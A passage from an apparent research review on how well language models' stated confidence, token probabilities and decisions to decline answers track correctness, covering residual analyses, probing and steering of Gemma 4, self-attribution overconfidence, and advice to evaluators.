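He reasons that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual left after removing token probability should be mostly noise and predict neither errors nor declines. If stated confidence also contains a readiness to commit, the residual should predict declines but not errors. Ratings given as labels showed the second pattern. The residual's median AUROC was 0.64 for declining and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. When he instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the residual still predicted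 both, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69.

But the test works only if the noise affects the rating without affecting the decision to decline. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a token probability of 70%, and gets 70 right. Its estimate is 80% for half of the questions and 60% for the other half, and this error is unrelated to which answers are right. The model states its estimate and declines when that estimate is below 65%.

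Token probability is the same for all 100 questions, so subtracting its effect leaves the differences between the ratings unchanged. The residual then predicts declining perfectly but doesn't predict correctness at all. This is a more extreme version of what Kumaran found, yet the model has only estimated its chance of being right and acted on that estimate. This requires the model to make the same error when it rates an answer and when it later decides whether to keep it. That seems plausible, since it is judging the same answer both times.

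In a few cases, a lower residual went with slightly more right answers, which pure noise wouldn't produce on average. Kumaran takes this, probably correctly, as evidence that the residual isn't extra information about correctness. But the pattern doesn't rule out a noisy estimate combined with a rating scale that has a ceiling. For the answers most likely to be right, a straight-line fit can predict a higher rating than the scale allows, giving those answers a negative residual.

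The measurements from inside Gemma 4 are ambiguous in the same way. A probe that read the model's activations just after it had answered, before it saw the option to decline, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would decline. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Just before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for declining and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the later decision appeared once the model had answered.

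Kumaran also used the activation steering described in the previous section to push these internal numbers along a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probability. Pushing them towards low confidence made the model decline more often. Stated confidence and declining therefore seem to share a cause inside the model, which could be either a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate.

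Changing the payoffs would help separate a model's estimate of its correctness from its willingness to answer. An experimenter could announce a harsh penalty for wrong answers before the model rates its confidence in an answer it has already given. The penalty doesn't change whether that answer is right, so an estimate of correctness should stay the same while the model declines more often. If the rating also falls, it at least partly reflects the model's willingness to answer.

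### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models a four-option multiple-choice question with one option given as the answer. The answer appeared in the model's own earlier message in one version of the conversation and in the user's message in the other. The model then rated its confidence that the answer was right.

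The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18.1 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 26.8 points when they chose among seven labels from "very low" to "very high". It was 15.8 points when the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the model replying "true" when asked whether the answer was right. GPT-5.2, which they tested separately, showed differences of 11.2, 22.2 and 7.6 points on the same three measures. A tendency to flatter the user would have made the models less confident in answers that appeared to be their own.

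Each question had only one right answer, so a consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% for answers attributed to the model, and from 135% to 243% for those attributed to the user.

The experimenters placed each of the four options in the model's message in turn, including ones it would never have chosen, so the result shows that models give higher ratings to answers attributed to them. This may not be the same as overrating answers they really produced. The percentage question also differed slightly, asking about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. However, the gap in ratings also appeared in versions without listed options, including one with open general-knowledge questions, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points.

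Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for a confidence rating. This reduced calibration error with all three methods. It won't necessarily improve monitoring sensitivity, because subtracting 18 points from every rating would leave their order unchanged. It may also make the ratings predict declining less well, since a model deciding whether to withhold an answer judges that answer as its own.

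### Predicting one format from another

The Qwen2.5 models declined about 3,500 questions for which they gave confidence ratings of 90 or higher on a 0–100 scale. With a threshold of two thirds, they should have declined none of these. An evaluator predicting from the ratings alone would therefore have expected at most 1,879 declines out of 15,000.

How often a model declines is no safer a guide to its confidence, because a model that rarely declines may have a low threshold for answering rather than high confidence. Comparing one model's ratings with another model's declines has the same weakness as comparing people's ratings with monkeys' bets, because the difference may come from the format.

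The best measure of confidence depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. For each of his four language models without reasoning, Kumaran combined token probability and both kinds of stated confidence in one statistical model. Stated confidence added a median of only 2% of the variation in correctness that the three measures explained together. For declining, the more useful of the two stated ratings added a median of 34%. An evaluator who wants to find errors should therefore use token probabilities where they are available and informative, or agreement among repeated answers where the budget allows. An evaluator who wants to know what a model will decline should give it the option to decline.

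If only ratings are practical for the full test, the evaluator can give a few hundred of the questions in both formats and check how well the ratings predict the declines. The evaluator should use separate conversations for the two formats, because asking for a rating greatly changed GPT-5 mini's decline rate. The decline prompt should also state the payoffs that will apply in use, since ratings that predict declines under a mild penalty may not do so under a harsh one.
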